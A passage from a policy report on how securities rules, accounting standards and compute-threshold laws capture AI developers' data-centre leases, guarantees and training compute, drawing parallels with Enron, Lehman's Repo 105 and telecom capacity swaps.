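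Researchers disagree about whether tenants also shifted to payments that the rule leaves out, such as rent that varies with use. Some have found that companies replaced operating leases with short-term and variable ones. Heese, Shin and Wang (2023), in *Variable Leases under ASC 842*, found that reported minimum commitments fell by 3.5% after companies adopted the standard, but attributed the fall to companies applying it properly. They also found that variable payments were as persistent and predictable as operating-lease expenses, which weakens the case for leaving them out. This matters for data centres, where a tenant may pay for electricity and extra chip-hours as it uses them.

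None of these studies is about AI. The chips in data centres last only four to six years, which gives tenants a reason for short leases that does not apply to airlines.

### Conduits and expected-loss notes

FIN 46 caused an immediate problem for the many large banks that sponsored conduits. These vehicles bought safe assets, such as companies' unpaid invoices, and paid for them by selling short-term debt called commercial paper. CFO magazine put conduit assets at $55 billion for Citigroup, $39.5 billion for Bank One and about $20 billion for JP Morgan Chase. Because the banks covered most of the conduits' likely losses, they would have had to consolidate the conduits under the new rule and hold more capital.

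But the expected losses were tiny, and a bank could sell them by issuing an "expected-loss note" that would absorb a little more than the losses its models predicted. The outside investor who bought the note then bore most of the expected losses and had to consolidate the whole conduit, while the bank still bore the risk of larger, unlikely losses. In CFO's example, a $100 million pool has expected losses of 0.20%, or $200,000. Paying the investor a 25% return costs the bank $50,000 a year and keeps the $100 million off its balance sheet.

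Mellon, a Pittsburgh bank, had a $1.2 billion conduit that had not come close to a loss in twelve years. Its auditors would not accept an expected loss of zero, so its staff simulated thousands of combinations of defaults and estimated the expected loss at less than 0.10%. Mellon could therefore avoid reporting the other 99.9% of the conduit if someone else agreed to take roughly the first $1.2 million of losses. GlobalCapital's *Expected Loss Notes Could Solve CDO Consolidation Puzzle* described a plan to sell hedge funds notes that would bear such first losses. The funds would then consolidate the vehicles.

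All this was lawful, and the trade press covered it. The rule had some of its intended effect. *Altering Investment Decisions to Manage Financial Reporting Outcomes* (Bens and Monahan, 2008) showed that the volume of conduit paper began to fall as soon as the standard setters proposed FIN 46, mainly because North American banks sponsored less of it. The banks that stayed in the business entered into costly restructurings to avoid consolidation.

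By July 2007 conduits held more than $1.3 trillion. That summer investors stopped buying the conduits' commercial paper, and the losses fell on the banks. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez found that outside investors lost little, because the banks had guaranteed the conduits in ways that reduced the banks' capital requirements without passing the risk on to investors.

Citigroup rescued a related kind of vehicle, the structured investment vehicle (SIV), which funded longer-term assets with a mix of commercial paper and medium-term notes. It advised seven SIVs and had promised to buy up to $10 billion of their commercial paper. According to *Citi bails out struggling SIVs*, it had to do so when they could not sell the paper elsewhere. Citigroup had also said it had no plans to bring the SIVs onto its books, according to the Daily Herald's *Citigroup will assume control of 7 structured investment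 vehicles*, but on 13 December 2007 it took on all seven.

A fact sheet from Citigroup (2007) listed $62 billion of SIV assets, including $13 billion of cash. The outside investors who would take the first losses held notes worth $2.5 billion, or 4% of the total. The same month, Citigroup consolidated about $25 billion of other commercial paper, which it had promised to buy if investors would not, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Citi Details ABCP CDO Exposures*. In 2009 the standard setters dropped the expected-loss calculation for most vehicles and adopted the current test of power and exposure, which has no numerical threshold that a bank could structure a vehicle to avoid.

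### Lehman's Repo 105

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, removed assets from its balance sheet for about a week at a time. Banks often borrow through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which they hand over securities for cash and agree to buy them back days later. An ordinary repo is a loan, so the securities stay on the balance sheet. The accounting rule at the time could be read to allow a bank to record a sale if it handed over enough extra securities. Lehman gave at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash and recorded a sale.

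Lehman then used the cash it received for the securities to pay other debts, which shrank both its assets and its liabilities. A few days after the quarter ended, it borrowed the money again and took the securities back. Suppose a bank has $300 billion of assets and $20 billion of equity, a ratio of assets to equity of 15. If it moves $50 billion of assets out before the quarter ends, it reports a ratio of 12.5. At the last three quarter-ends for which Lehman published accounts before it failed, the amounts moved were $38.6 billion, $49.1 billion and $50.4 billion.

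The public learned of this in March 2010 from the bankruptcy examiner, Anton Valukas. ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says* describes the legal opinion Lehman relied on. Valukas found enough evidence to support a claim that Lehman's filings had misled investors, because the filings never mentioned the practice and said that Lehman treated repos as loans. He did so without deciding whether the transactions met the letter of the accounting rule. A former Lehman controller, Martin Kelly, told him that even a careful reader of the filings could not have detected the practice.

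In 2011 the standard setters removed the extra-collateral test that had allowed the treatment. In 2010 the SEC proposed requiring companies to report their average and maximum short-term borrowing during each quarter as well as the closing balance, but it never adopted the rule.

### Capacity swaps at Global Crossing and Qwest

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. Some then sold capacity to one another. Global Crossing, which owned undersea and long-distance cables, and Qwest, a telephone and network company, both made deals in which each side bought long-term rights to use the other's network for a similar price, often at the end of a quarter.

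Suppose two telecom carriers each sell the other 20 years of network capacity for $100 million. Neither gains any cash overall. But a carrier that records its sale as revenue immediately and spreads the cost of its purchase over the 20 years reports $100 million of revenue and only $5 million of expense from the purchase in the first year. Qwest recorded the revenue immediately. Global Crossing spread it out in its formal accounts but included the cash from these deals in "cash revenue", an unofficial figure it promoted to investors.

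Roy Olofson, a finance executive at Global Crossing, complained about the practice in August 2001. His letter became public after the company filed for bankruptcy the following January, and Congress and the SEC investigated. In 2004 Qwest paid a $250 million penalty to settle SEC charges that it had fraudulently recorded $3.8 billion of revenue from capacity and one-off equipment sales. By then, the SEC's staff had told carriers to record such exchanges at the book value of what they gave up, which produces no revenue. A 2004 standard applied the idea more widely, allowing a gain on an exchange of assets only if the exchange is expected to change the company's future cash flows significantly.

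### Counterparts in AI computing

Today a tenant might design its leases around the accounting cut-offs for likely renewals, probable guarantee payments and leases of a year or less. It would sign short fixed terms with many options to extend, which a reader would find in its lease and commitments notes. Meta's four-year leases at Hyperion and El Paso follow this pattern, which would suit either a company that wants a small liability or one that expects to replace its chips. The SEC staff's approach in 2005 could help to separate the two explanations. One short lease proves little, but if most large data centre leases had terms that kept renewals out of the accounts while the landlords' debts ran for decades, the need to replace chips would be a less convincing explanation.

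Developers also face numerical cutoffs outside accounting, such as California's threshold of 10^26 training operations. A company could plan a training run to end just below the threshold, or leave the later rounds of training out of its count. No securities filing would show either. Estimates of training compute based on payments can differ by a factor of 36, so they are far too imprecise to detect a run that stopped 1% short.

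Enron's partners and the buyers of expected-loss notes took on control or a thin layer of risk, while the sponsor kept most of the potential losses. The equivalent in a data centre vehicle is a financier with power over the property and a tenant that absorbs any fall in its value. The note on variable interest entities, especially the maximum exposure to loss, is the place to look for this split. Meta's note on Hyperion is good evidence that the split exists there, but it is much less clear whether it was the purpose of the deal.

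A transaction can look different depending on how many of its contracts an accountant considers together, which the SEC's staff called the "unit of account" problem. Accountants test Meta's stake, lease and guarantee separately, but someone estimating Meta's obligations can consider them together.

Timing matters most for figures that describe a single day. A company could sell a half-built campus to a vehicle in late December and buy it back in January, or ask a supplier to delay handing over a hall of chips until a few days after the quarter ends. The delayed lease would still appear in the footnote on leases not yet commenced, so only the balance sheet would be misleading. A repurchase would appear in the next quarterly report or in the note on events after the reporting date. There is no public sign of such reversals in the large AI deals. Meta announced its two transfers in October and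 July, both early in a quarter, and has not announced buying either campus back.

Anthropic's heavy use of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 is a lawful example of the gap between what a company reports for a single day and what it does over a whole quarter. Its long-term commitments excluded almost all of this capacity, but its expenses for the period included the cost.

Of these patterns, guarantees have the strongest current evidence. Broadcom has promised up to $29 billion, Meta initially guaranteed about $28 billion and $13 billion on two campuses, Nvidia guaranteed $3.5 billion, and Oracle guaranteed $3.3 billion. Together these total about $77 billion, not counting Alphabet's guarantees. These are upper limits, and the companies may never pay most of this. The companies disclose the amounts in their filings, in notes on guarantees, commitments and unconsolidated entities.

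The Raptors failed because Enron's shares and investments fell together. AI guarantees carry a milder form of the same risk. If demand for AI collapsed, Anthropic might stop paying its rent, the chips would resell for less and Broadcom would sell fewer new ones, all at about the same time. Unlike the Raptors, Broadcom has other businesses and could pay from real earnings. The risk is greater when a guarantor's main income also comes from AI.

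Citigroup's experience suggests that a company's actual exposure may exceed the maximum in its filing. Citigroup had promised to buy $10 billion of its SIVs' paper and ended up taking responsibility for almost five times as much in non-cash assets. A sponsor may pay more than it contractually owes to protect its reputation or access to credit, and no accounting rule requires it to estimate the extra amount in advance.

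In AI, the counterpart of a capacity swap is a supplier investing in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. Amazon's dealings with Anthropic fit this pattern, as does Nvidia's planned investment in the vehicle that would buy its chips for xAI. To detect it, a reader would compare the supplier's notes on investments and related parties with its revenue and backlog. The pattern would inflate reported commitments, so a regulator who relied on the totals would expect more computing than anyone was going to use.

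One important weakness in the comparison with telecom swaps is that the carriers traded capacity they did not need, while Anthropic paid well above its long-term prices to get more capacity at short notice. That is strong evidence of real demand in 2026, though we can infer little from it about contracts for capacity in the 2030s. Most of the money also flows from Anthropic to Amazon, since Anthropic's commitment is many times larger than Amazon's investment.

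### The argument from disclosure

Defenders of today's deals can argue that comparing them with past scandals is unfair because the companies publish their terms. Lehman hid its repos, and Enron hid who was behind Chewco. Meta has disclosed its stake, the initial rent and the size of its guarantee, and Broadcom has disclosed its maximum payment. Gonzales, of Moody's, made a similar point about the large cloud companies' leases. Nothing in the public record of these deals resembles Lehman's false statement about repos.

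This is a convincing defence against the charge of fraud, but a less convincing reason to trust the totals. Banks sold expected-loss notes openly, and in 2003 CFO magazine explained exactly how they worked, yet conduits still left the banks with the losses four years later. Companies had also published their lease payments for decades before anyone produced the $1.25 trillion estimate.

Today's disclosure is also incomplete. Meta has not published the rent on renewal or the schedule of its guarantee, and Broadcom does not name Anthropic. Enron's filings show that a company can disclose many facts about a deal without making clear who would lose money. Readers can usually work that out for AI deals, but only by combining several companies' filings with press releases and reports from lenders.

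### Warning signs

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so one alone is only a reason to look further. Several in the same deal are more serious.

1. **Lease terms that bunch below a threshold.** Compare the fixed term with the life of the building and the length of the landlord's debt. If the debt lasts much longer than the lease, find out who is expected to pay it.
2. **An outside owner with little to lose.** Subtract guarantees, reserve accounts and loans from the sponsor. Subtracting its two reserve accounts cut Chewco's 3% to 1.3%.
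3. **A guarantor that depends on the tenant's industry.** Check how much of its revenue comes from AI, and whether it has promised to pay in its own shares.
4. **Assets that leave before a reporting date and return after it.** Look at the next quarterly report for repurchases from the same buyer.
5. **Interest that is too high for the debt.** If a company pays 5% a year and reports $400 million of interest for a quarter, it owed about $32 billion on average. A closing balance of $20 billion needs an explanation.
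6. **Purchases and sales of similar size between the same two companies.** Check whether cash moved in both directions, and whether either side is using what it bought.
7. **Insiders on both sides.** Fastow managed partnerships that traded with his employer. The related-party note and the annual proxy statement, which listed companies send to shareholders before a vote, should identify such interests. A disclosed interest can be lawful, but the terms deserve a closer look.
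8. **Details that disappear.** Compare the wording of the same note from one quarter to the next, particularly the length of guarantees and the conditions on leases.
9. **A change of auditor soon after a difficult transaction.** A listed company has to report the change on Form 8-K and describe any recent disagreements with the old auditor about accounting or disclosure.

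## What securities regulators can require

Most gaps in the public record of AI computing exist because no rule requires companies to disclose the missing information. Two bodies could write such a rule for listed companies. The SEC decides what goes into a filing outside the accounts, mainly through Regulation S-K. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, whose standards the SEC recognises, decides what goes into the accounts and their notes.

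Congress allows the SEC to require whatever disclosure it finds necessary to protect investors or serve the public interest. Many items in Regulation S-K have no materiality condition, so companies must answer them even when the answers would not matter to investors. But before adopting a rule, the SEC must consider the rule's effects on competition and on companies' ability to raise money, and a court can strike the rule down. The SEC's reporting rules do not apply to private companies such as OpenAI.

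### A training run and a lease of similar size

Suppose Google spends $1 billion on training one model. Alphabet earned about $132 billion in 2025, so the run would cost 0.8% of a year's profit. At Meta, which earned about $60 billion, the same run would cost 1.7%. Accountants often start from a rule of thumb that a sum below 5% of profit is unlikely to be material. The SEC's staff warned in 1999 against relying on this alone, since a small sum can turn a loss into a profit or conceal a crime. As a rough guide to scale, a run would have to cost about $6.6 billion at Alphabet or $3.0 billion at Meta to reach 5%.

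$6.6 billion would buy Google between 3.5 × 10^27 and 9.4 × 10^27 operations of training, assuming 15% to 40% utilisation and $1 per H100-hour, which is more than Epoch AI thinks Google pays for its own chips. A training run could therefore be 35 times California's legal threshold and still look immaterial to Alphabet's investors.

TeraWulf's Kentucky lease to Anthropic brings in about $950 million a year, nearly the same as the cost of the hypothetical training run. But TeraWulf had to report the lease because its total value was two and a half times the company's market value.

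A company can keep even a material fact private unless a rule requires disclosure or silence would make another of its statements misleading. No SEC form has an item for training compute, and companies include the cost of a training run in research and development expense without listing it separately. A run matters more to investors in a company that sells only AI models, because a failure could delay the next product. That company might then have to warn of lower revenue, but it still would not have to publish the number of operations used in training.

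### Known trends and the table dropped in 2020

In the discussion of results and liquidity, management must describe known trends and uncertainties that are "reasonably likely" to have a material effect. Cooley PubCo (2020), a law firm's blog on securities rules, explains that managers first judge how likely an event is. If they decide it isn't remote, or can't tell, they must consider what would follow if it happened and disclose it if a reasonable investor would want to know.

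The test for known trends and uncertainties covers much of what AI developers do. A company has a known trend if its contracts will triple its computing bill next year, and a known uncertainty if a supplier has yet to borrow the money for a data centre it has promised. But the company chooses the wording and level of detail, and since 2021 it has had no set format for reporting its obligations.

The SEC used to require every listed company except the smallest to publish a table of its contractual obligations. The table sorted them into five types, including leases and purchase obligations, and into four periods: the next year, years two and three, years four and five, and everything later. It had no materiality threshold. In November 2020 the SEC voted three to two to drop the requirement.

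*Management's Discussion and Analysis, Selected Financial Data, and Supplementary Financial Information* (2021) explains why the SEC stopped requiring companies to publish a table of their contractual obligations. Much of the table already repeated the notes to the accounts, where companies tag figures so that software can extract them. One multinational with hundreds of subsidiaries complained that the table took a great deal of time to prepare and was not used to run the business. Opponents of the change answered that investors need all the cash commitments in one place, especially in a crisis. The SEC conceded that some information might be lost, and added a duty to discuss material cash needs, including the type of obligation and the relevant period.

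The two dissenting commissioners, Allison Lee and Caroline Crenshaw, objected that accounting rules do not always require companies to disclose purchase obligations, which the SEC's release also acknowledged. Purchase obligations were the most important part of the contractual obligations table for AI computing, because a developer that buys capacity as a cloud service often has no other duty to publish what it will pay.

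If payments were equal each year, the old table would have listed the invented $90 billion, five-year cloud contract from the start of this report as $18 billion in the first year, $36 billion in the next two and $36 billion in the last two. Today the developer could combine the contract with its other purchases and give a total and a range of years.

Some companies go further. Microsoft still publishes a table, though it covers only two periods, the next fiscal year and everything later. Anthropic put a table of obligations in its prospectus. But companies now decide for themselves what to count, which helps explain why Alphabet, Meta and Amazon count purchase commitments differently. The old table was also incomplete because it covered only binding promises, so it would have left out most of Anthropic's first SpaceX contract.

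The same vote abolished the separate section on off-balance-sheet arrangements that the SEC had introduced after Enron. One commenter warned that this would let managers hide such arrangements. Companies must instead discuss them if they are material, under an instruction that explicitly covers guarantees and obligations to unconsolidated vehicles. The instruction still covers Meta's guarantee at Hyperion, but readers can no longer look for it under a fixed heading.

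### Filing the contract itself

A listed company must sometimes publish the whole contract. Item 601 of Regulation S-K requires it to file material contracts made outside the ordinary course of business. Ordinary contracts are exempt, with four exceptions:

- contracts with insiders, including large shareholders whom the filing names;
- contracts on which the business is "substantially dependent";
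- purchases or sales of property and equipment worth more than 15% of the company's fixed assets;
- material leases of property that the filing describes.

The last exception may cover a developer's data centre leases but not its cloud contracts. The first could cover contracts with a supplier that is also a large shareholder, as Amazon may be in Anthropic.

Since 2019 a company filing a contract has been able to black out terms without asking the SEC first, provided that the terms are not material and the company treats them as confidential. SEC staff can ask for the full text afterwards. A company would most want to remove the price per chip, quantities and delivery dates, all of which a reader needs to estimate compute.

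The best-known test of the rule involved Anthropic's contract with SpaceX. Usvyatsky and McKenna (2026), in *Post-mortem*, counted 56 comments in the SEC staff's first letter to SpaceX about its draft prospectus, compared with an average of 22 in a recent sample of 50 offerings. On 29 May 2026, after SpaceX added the $1.25 billion monthly fee to its prospectus, the staff wrote, "Please tell us what consideration you gave to filing this agreement."

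SpaceX replied on 1 June that renting out computing was ordinary business and that the company was not substantially dependent on Anthropic. It said other customers would quickly take the capacity and either side could leave on 90 days' notice (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). SpaceX listed on 12 June without filing the contract.

Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, argued that SpaceX depended on the contract, however the prospectus described it, because the contract was worth about $15 billion a year and SpaceX's 2025 revenue was $18.7 billion. But SpaceX's point about other customers was stronger than that comparison suggests. Four days after the reply, Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, which is evidence that SpaceX could find buyers at high prices.

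Anthropic's prospectus described several agreements with SpaceX, signed or amended between May and October and worth up to $120.5 billion, compared with $84.5 billion in a leaked draft. Neither side can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. At full delivery Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, which is twice SpaceX's total revenue in 2025. Both of SpaceX's reasons are weaker now, because it is committed for longer and a customer of that size would be much harder to replace.

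In July, Cape Fear Advisors expected SpaceX to disclose any material change to the contract in a filing, because companies have to report important amendments on Form 8-K. SpaceX filed ten of these reports between its prospectus and the end of October, but the only one about a material agreement concerned its merger with Cursor, an AI coding company. The public learned the contract's new terms from the customer instead. The duty to report amendments covers only contracts outside the ordinary course of business. By classifying the contract as ordinary in June, SpaceX avoided both filing it and reporting later changes to it.

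The staff could ask again when it reviews SpaceX's first annual report. It keeps its questions confidential until at least 20 business days after an offering takes effect, and SpaceX's letters became public a month after its shares started trading. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, so its letters could appear from mid-December. They may show whether the staff questioned how Anthropic counted its conditional commitments.

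### Auditors and enforcement

In its critical audit matter on Hyperion, EY told readers which judgement had been hardest to check. Cape Fear Advisors points out that auditors of newly listed companies do not report critical audit matters in the prospectus, only from the first annual report. Anthropic's first should therefore appear by the end of March 2027, and the accounting for its long leases and its chip vehicle is an obvious candidate. Auditors read the liquidity discussion for inconsistencies but do not audit it, and nobody audits figures for chips or megawatts.

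The SEC's enforcement staff can demand contracts, emails and testimony, so it could find out what a listed developer has promised. It normally keeps that material confidential unless it brings a case. To win a case, it has to show that the company made a misleading statement, left out something a rule required or kept inadequate records. A developer that follows the current rules and never mentions training compute has done none of these things.

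In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule for a pure omission, even if the SEC's rules required the missing information. A pure omission means the company said nothing about the subject. Investors who buy under a prospectus have a stronger claim, because a separate law lets them sue over required facts that the prospectus omits.

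The anti-fraud rule also applies to private companies that sell shares, including OpenAI. If OpenAI gives investors a false figure for its computing capacity, the SEC can sue. This makes developers' voluntary disclosures more reliable, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against disclosing anything that isn't required.

### Where the rules were heading in late 2026

The SEC's current priority is to reduce disclosure. In January its chair, Paul Atkins, opened a review of Regulation S-K. The aim, according to his *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), is to get material information from companies and "avoid compelling the disclosure of immaterial information". Training compute at Google or Meta would count as immaterial.

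On 5 May the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly Form 10-Q reports each year with one half-yearly Form 10-S that asks for the same kinds of information (Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer, 2026, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*). Investor groups including the CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, told the SEC that this would widen information gaps (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*). Four Wharton academics argued that the SEC overstated the plan's benefits and understated its harms (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026, *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?*).

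The change would matter for AI commitments because they grow quickly. Microsoft's leases not yet commenced rose by $132.5 billion in a single quarter. Fewer reports would also give readers fewer chances to catch a detail that a company later drops. For example, the length of Meta's Hyperion guarantee appeared in a September report that a company on a half-yearly schedule would not have filed.

The other proposal, of 19 May, would change the size categories that decide how much a company must disclose. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief* (2026) estimates that 81% of reporting companies would qualify for the lighter rules now reserved for small and young ones. Only "large accelerated filers" would face the full requirements. To be in that category, a company would need $2 billion of publicly held shares, up from $700 million. It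 would also need to have been public for 60 months instead of 12, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*.

The 60-month condition applies to companies of any size, so SpaceX and Anthropic would get the lighter treatment until 2031, although they are among the largest companies in the world. Small companies never had to publish the old obligations table, so if a later SEC restored it on the original terms, Anthropic might be exempt.

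Both were still proposals in late November. The same month, the SEC proposed cutting disclosure of executives' pay, and Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that existing rules apply until the SEC adopts new ones.

Accounting standards change more slowly. In 2025 the Financial Accounting Standards Board consulted the public on its future work, including whether one consolidation test could replace its current two. That same year, the International Accounting Standards Board began reviewing how IFRS 16 works in practice. Either project could eventually change how companies account for data centre vehicles or lease terms, but the current US lease standard took effect fourteen years after the SEC's staff called for a new one.

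The SEC decides when a prospectus takes effect, so it can delay an offering, and legislators can ask it to do so. On 9 June 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the agency about SpaceX's offering. Law360's *Warren Asks SEC To Delay SpaceX IPO Over 'Troubling' Risks* reported that she wanted a delay because she saw "troubling gaps" in the company's books. SpaceX's shares started trading three days after her letter.

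### The changes that would help most

The most useful single addition would be the megawatts of electrical capacity a company uses now and has contracted for each later year. Estimates based on dollars depend on a price per chip-hour that can vary sixfold between developers, while computing power per megawatt varies less than twofold between the H100 and the newer GB200. The SEC already requires companies to report physical quantities that determine their value, such as oil producers' barrels of proved reserves. Landlords such as TeraWulf publish megawatts to attract investors. Developers would object that rivals could see their expansion plans, but a company-wide total by year would reveal much less than a list of sites. The total would also be easy to collect, since any company that pays for power knows how much it has contracted.

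Requiring start dates would burden companies even less. Microsoft gives a window of several years for the start of $329.1 billion of leases, while Amazon splits its own figure by year. The main objection is legal, because construction can run late and companies do not want shareholders to sue over missed dates. The law protects many forecasts in the liquidity discussion from private suits, but not those in the financial statements or in an initial public offering. The dates should therefore go in the liquidity discussion, and companies going public would need extra protection.

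A company could also publish the rent it would owe if it used every renewal option, alongside the rent for the fixed term. For Hyperion, the figures would be about $62 billion and $12.3 billion, if the initial rent stayed the same. Companies could reasonably object that optional rent is not an obligation, and that revealing how likely they are to renew would weaken them in negotiations with landlords. Publishing the maximum avoids the second problem because it doesn't reveal whether they intend to renew. The SEC may not need a new rule for this. Since 2021, companies have had to explain their most uncertain accounting estimates and, where the information is material and reasonably available, how much the reported figures depend on the assumptions. SEC staff could already use comment letters to ask for this explanation when a lease may last four years or twenty.

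For guarantees, Gonzales and Drake want investors to see material changes in the expected payout even while the tenant is more likely to stay than to leave. A rising expected payout would warn of losses in either case, because a fall in the building's value makes leaving more expensive and the lease less worth renewing. One objection is that nobody can reliably value a half-built data centre with one possible tenant, and an auditor would have to check the estimate. That is a fair reason to delay disclosure until the lease starts, but the objection is weaker after that, because Alphabet already revalues some of its backstops every quarter.

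Requiring suppliers to name their customers is the only one of these changes that would make a private developer's commitments public. Suppliers must currently report any customer that provides 10% or more of their revenue, but they need not name it. The revenue also comes years after the contract is signed. If the SEC applied the 10% test to backlog as well, and required the name, Oracle would almost certainly have to identify OpenAI and give the size of its commitment. Microsoft has already done this voluntarily. Suppliers would object that competitors could work out the price from a name, a sum and a delivery schedule. For a very large contract, competitors often could, so this change would do the most commercial harm of the five.

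All five would make listing a little less attractive, and OpenAI has said that some of its plans are easier as a private company. Disclosure is probably a small part of the decision whether to list. SpaceX and Anthropic each raised more than $80 billion by listing, and few private investors could supply as much. The incentive to stay private matters more for smaller developers, which can more easily raise the money they need elsewhere. Requiring suppliers to name their customers in filings would remove part of the advantage of staying private.

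### Two attempts to use investor law for public policy

The SEC has twice tried to collect information that people wanted mainly for reasons other than investment. In 2010 Congress ordered it to make listed companies investigate whether their products contained tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold that financed armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and expected companies to spend $3 billion to $4 billion on initial compliance. About 1,300 companies filed in 2014, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that two-thirds of them could not determine where their minerals came from.

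A federal appeals court struck down the part of the SEC's conflict minerals rule that would have made companies state that products had not been found "conflict free". The reporting duty survived because Congress had ordered it, whether or not the minerals mattered to investors. Companies learned more about their supply chains, and many smelters accepted outside audits. But the Government Accountability Office concluded in 2024 that the rule had not reduced violence in eastern Congo, and the people the filings informed had little influence over the armed groups there.

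The SEC wrote its climate rule without an instruction from Congress. Commissioners Lee and Crenshaw had called for such a rule when they dissented in 2020, arguing that voluntary climate disclosures were too inconsistent to compare. The version adopted in March 2024 required large companies to publish their direct emissions and those from the energy they bought, but only if the figures were material. Opponents sued, and the SEC suspended the rule within a month. In March 2025 a new majority stopped defending it in court, and no company ever had to file under it.

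A compute rule based on the SEC's general powers would face the same lawsuits. If the SEC responded by adding a materiality condition, as it did for emissions, Google could leave out a training run far above the legal threshold as immaterial. An order from Congress would remove that problem, and a number of operations would be easier to defend in court than a label such as "conflict free". But the SEC has no staff who could check the number. Only companies that already file with the SEC submit conflict-minerals reports, so a similar compute rule would cover Google, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic, but not OpenAI until it lists.

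## Reporting compute directly, and checking it against physical evidence

Securities rules do not require companies to disclose the number of operations in a training run, but a government can ask a developer for that number directly. Several laws mention it, but most use it only to decide which companies they cover, so a developer has to count its operations but need not report the result. As of December 2026, among the main European and American laws in force, only the EU's AI Act requires developers to report the count. The reports go to the European Commission, which does not publish them.

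| Measure | What compute does in it | Must the developer report the number? | Is the number public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes systemic risk | Yes, to the Commission | No |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26, the law applies | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Above 10^26, the law applies | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Helps decide who is covered | Not among its main duties | No |
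| US executive order of 2023, revoked | Above 10^26, the developer had to notify the government | Notice of the run; further details in confidence | No |
| White House accord of 2026, voluntary | None | No | No |

### The number the EU collects

A developer that offers a model in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will, and include the information that shows this. The developer must also document the computing resources it used for training and give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. Both duties apply regardless of where the company is based or whether it has listed its shares, so they cover OpenAI.

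The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form that developers use to tell the AI Office how many operations they used in training, to two significant figures, and how they measured them. They also state the training time in calendar days and chip-days. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only its safety chapter, but the AI Act's duties still apply to both companies.

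The chip-days allow a rough check on the reported compute. One H100 running for a day at its 16-bit peak performs about 8.5 × 10^19 operations, so 600,000 H100-days could produce at most 5.1 × 10^25. A developer that reported 1.5 × 10^25 would have achieved 29% of the peak, which is ordinary. One that reported 5 × 10^24 would have achieved only 10%, and the AI Office would have reason to ask why. Later rounds of training often run at such low rates, which could explain the figure.

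Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying false information. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The public can learn from that list that a model is large or otherwise worrying, but not how much compute went into it.

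### What the number includes

Heim and Koessler pointed out in 2024 that there was no standard method for measuring training compute. The Commission has since accepted any method whose result the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but deciding which compute to count can change the total by more than the measurement error does.

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 to generate synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the pre-training, so the model would stay below 10^26. California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.2 × 10^26, so SB 53 would apply to the model. The recital to the EU's AI Act also mentions synthetic data, which would bring the total to 1.4 × 10^26.

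Heim and Koessler left out the later rounds because researchers have established the link between compute and performance mainly for pre-training, and because other companies may fine-tune the same model many times. But they cite estimates that later improvements can raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A regulator interested in a model's abilities therefore has good reason to ask for the compute used in each stage separately, which would also make reports under different laws comparable.

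### Thresholds without a report

Under SB 53, a company must publish a transparency report for any model it releases that was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, and they report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. None of these documents has to include the number of operations. A company that publishes a required transparency report in effect confirms that it used more than 10^26, but readers cannot tell whether it used slightly more or twenty times as much.

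The law is weaker still for a developer just below the threshold. If it decides that its run took 9.9 × 10^25 operations, it has no obligations under SB 53 and does not have to show anyone the calculation.

New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described as a first among the states. An auditor could ask how a developer counted its operations, since the count helps decide whether the law applies. But the audit would check compliance and would not make the count public.

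The White House accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, does not use compute. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The controls they will examine are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These auditors might see training records but would have no duty to report on them.

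Who will check the auditors is also in dispute, and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this a loophole in the accord. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is fair, because an auditor that a developer chooses and pays has little reason to press for figures not mentioned in the accord.

A separate June 2026 executive order set up a federal framework for vetting the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reported that participation is voluntary. In September, a group of advocates asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While it stays confidential, the public cannot know whether the government asks for training compute.

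### The American duty that lapsed

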